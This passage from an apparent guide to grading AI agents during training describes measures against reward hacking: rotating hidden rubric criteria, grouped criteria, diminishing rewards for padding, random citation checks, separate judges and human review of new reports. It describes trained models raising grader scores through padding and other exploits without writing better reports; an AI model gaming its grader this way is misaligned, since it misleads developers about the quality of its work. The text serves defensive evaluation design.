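| Use different measures for training and final evaluation | Mistaking a higher training score for better work | A second grader, usually a more expensive one |

Yang and colleagues tested rotation by ignoring a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step. All answers to the same prompt were graded on the same criteria, so they could be compared fairly. The method needed no extra judge calls. In one science experiment, it raised the average score given by the stronger judge late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%.

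But even with rotation, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without it. Stopping training at the peak, when even the model trained without rotation scored 67.5%, would have worked better than continuing with or without rotation. The developer needs a separate measure to find that point, because the training score keeps rising.

Hiding criteria seems to conflict with Anthropic's advice that a task should make clear everything the grader checks. A reasonable compromise is to disclose the standard and keep the details private. The council could ask for "practical limits on the policy, with figures" without revealing that the grader looks for 300 heat pumps and 40 installers.

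To make padding less rewarding, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* puts related criteria into groups and gives credit only if an answer meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a condition that cancels the credit, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the score on the doctors' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 without reducing coverage, though the score stayed well below the untrained model's 54.1. However, one wrong verdict can make a good answer lose credit for the whole group.

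A coded score can instead give smaller rewards for each repetition. Bajemon and Rochet (2026), in *Scoring Without the Engine*, do this in a score for web pages:

adjusted score = 100 × √(raw score ÷ 100)

Raising a component from 0 to 25 earns 50 points, and raising it from 25 to 100 earns only another 50. In tests, exploiting the features that the score rewards gained at most 6 points out of 100. Other kinds of attack went undetected. The score was also only weakly correlated (0.11) with which pages AI search engines cited, so a score can be hard to inflate and still be of little use to an evaluator.

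If training uses 9,000 requests, with eight reports per request and 12 citations per report, verifying every citation would take 864,000 judgements about whether a source supports a claim. Checking three randomly chosen citations per report would cut this to 216,000. The agent can't predict which ones the grader will check, so it still has a reason to make all of them good.

As a separate measure, Yang and colleagues used a judge from a different company. It cost 20 times as much per token as some cheap judges, so they could afford to run it only every 20 training steps. A different judge using the same rubric will still miss whatever the rubric leaves out, so some checks should use no rubric.

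The final test also stops being independent if developers keep using it to choose between versions of an agent. They should use other tasks for those choices and save the final test for the version they intend to release.

People need to grade reports from the newly trained agent, because their marks on older reports can't show whether it has learned a new way to raise its score without writing better reports. Grading another 62 reports would take the energy adviser 31 more hours, but grading a smaller sample after each round of training could still give an early warning. If the training score and average report length keep rising while the adviser's marks stay flat or fall, the developer should read the reports before training any further.
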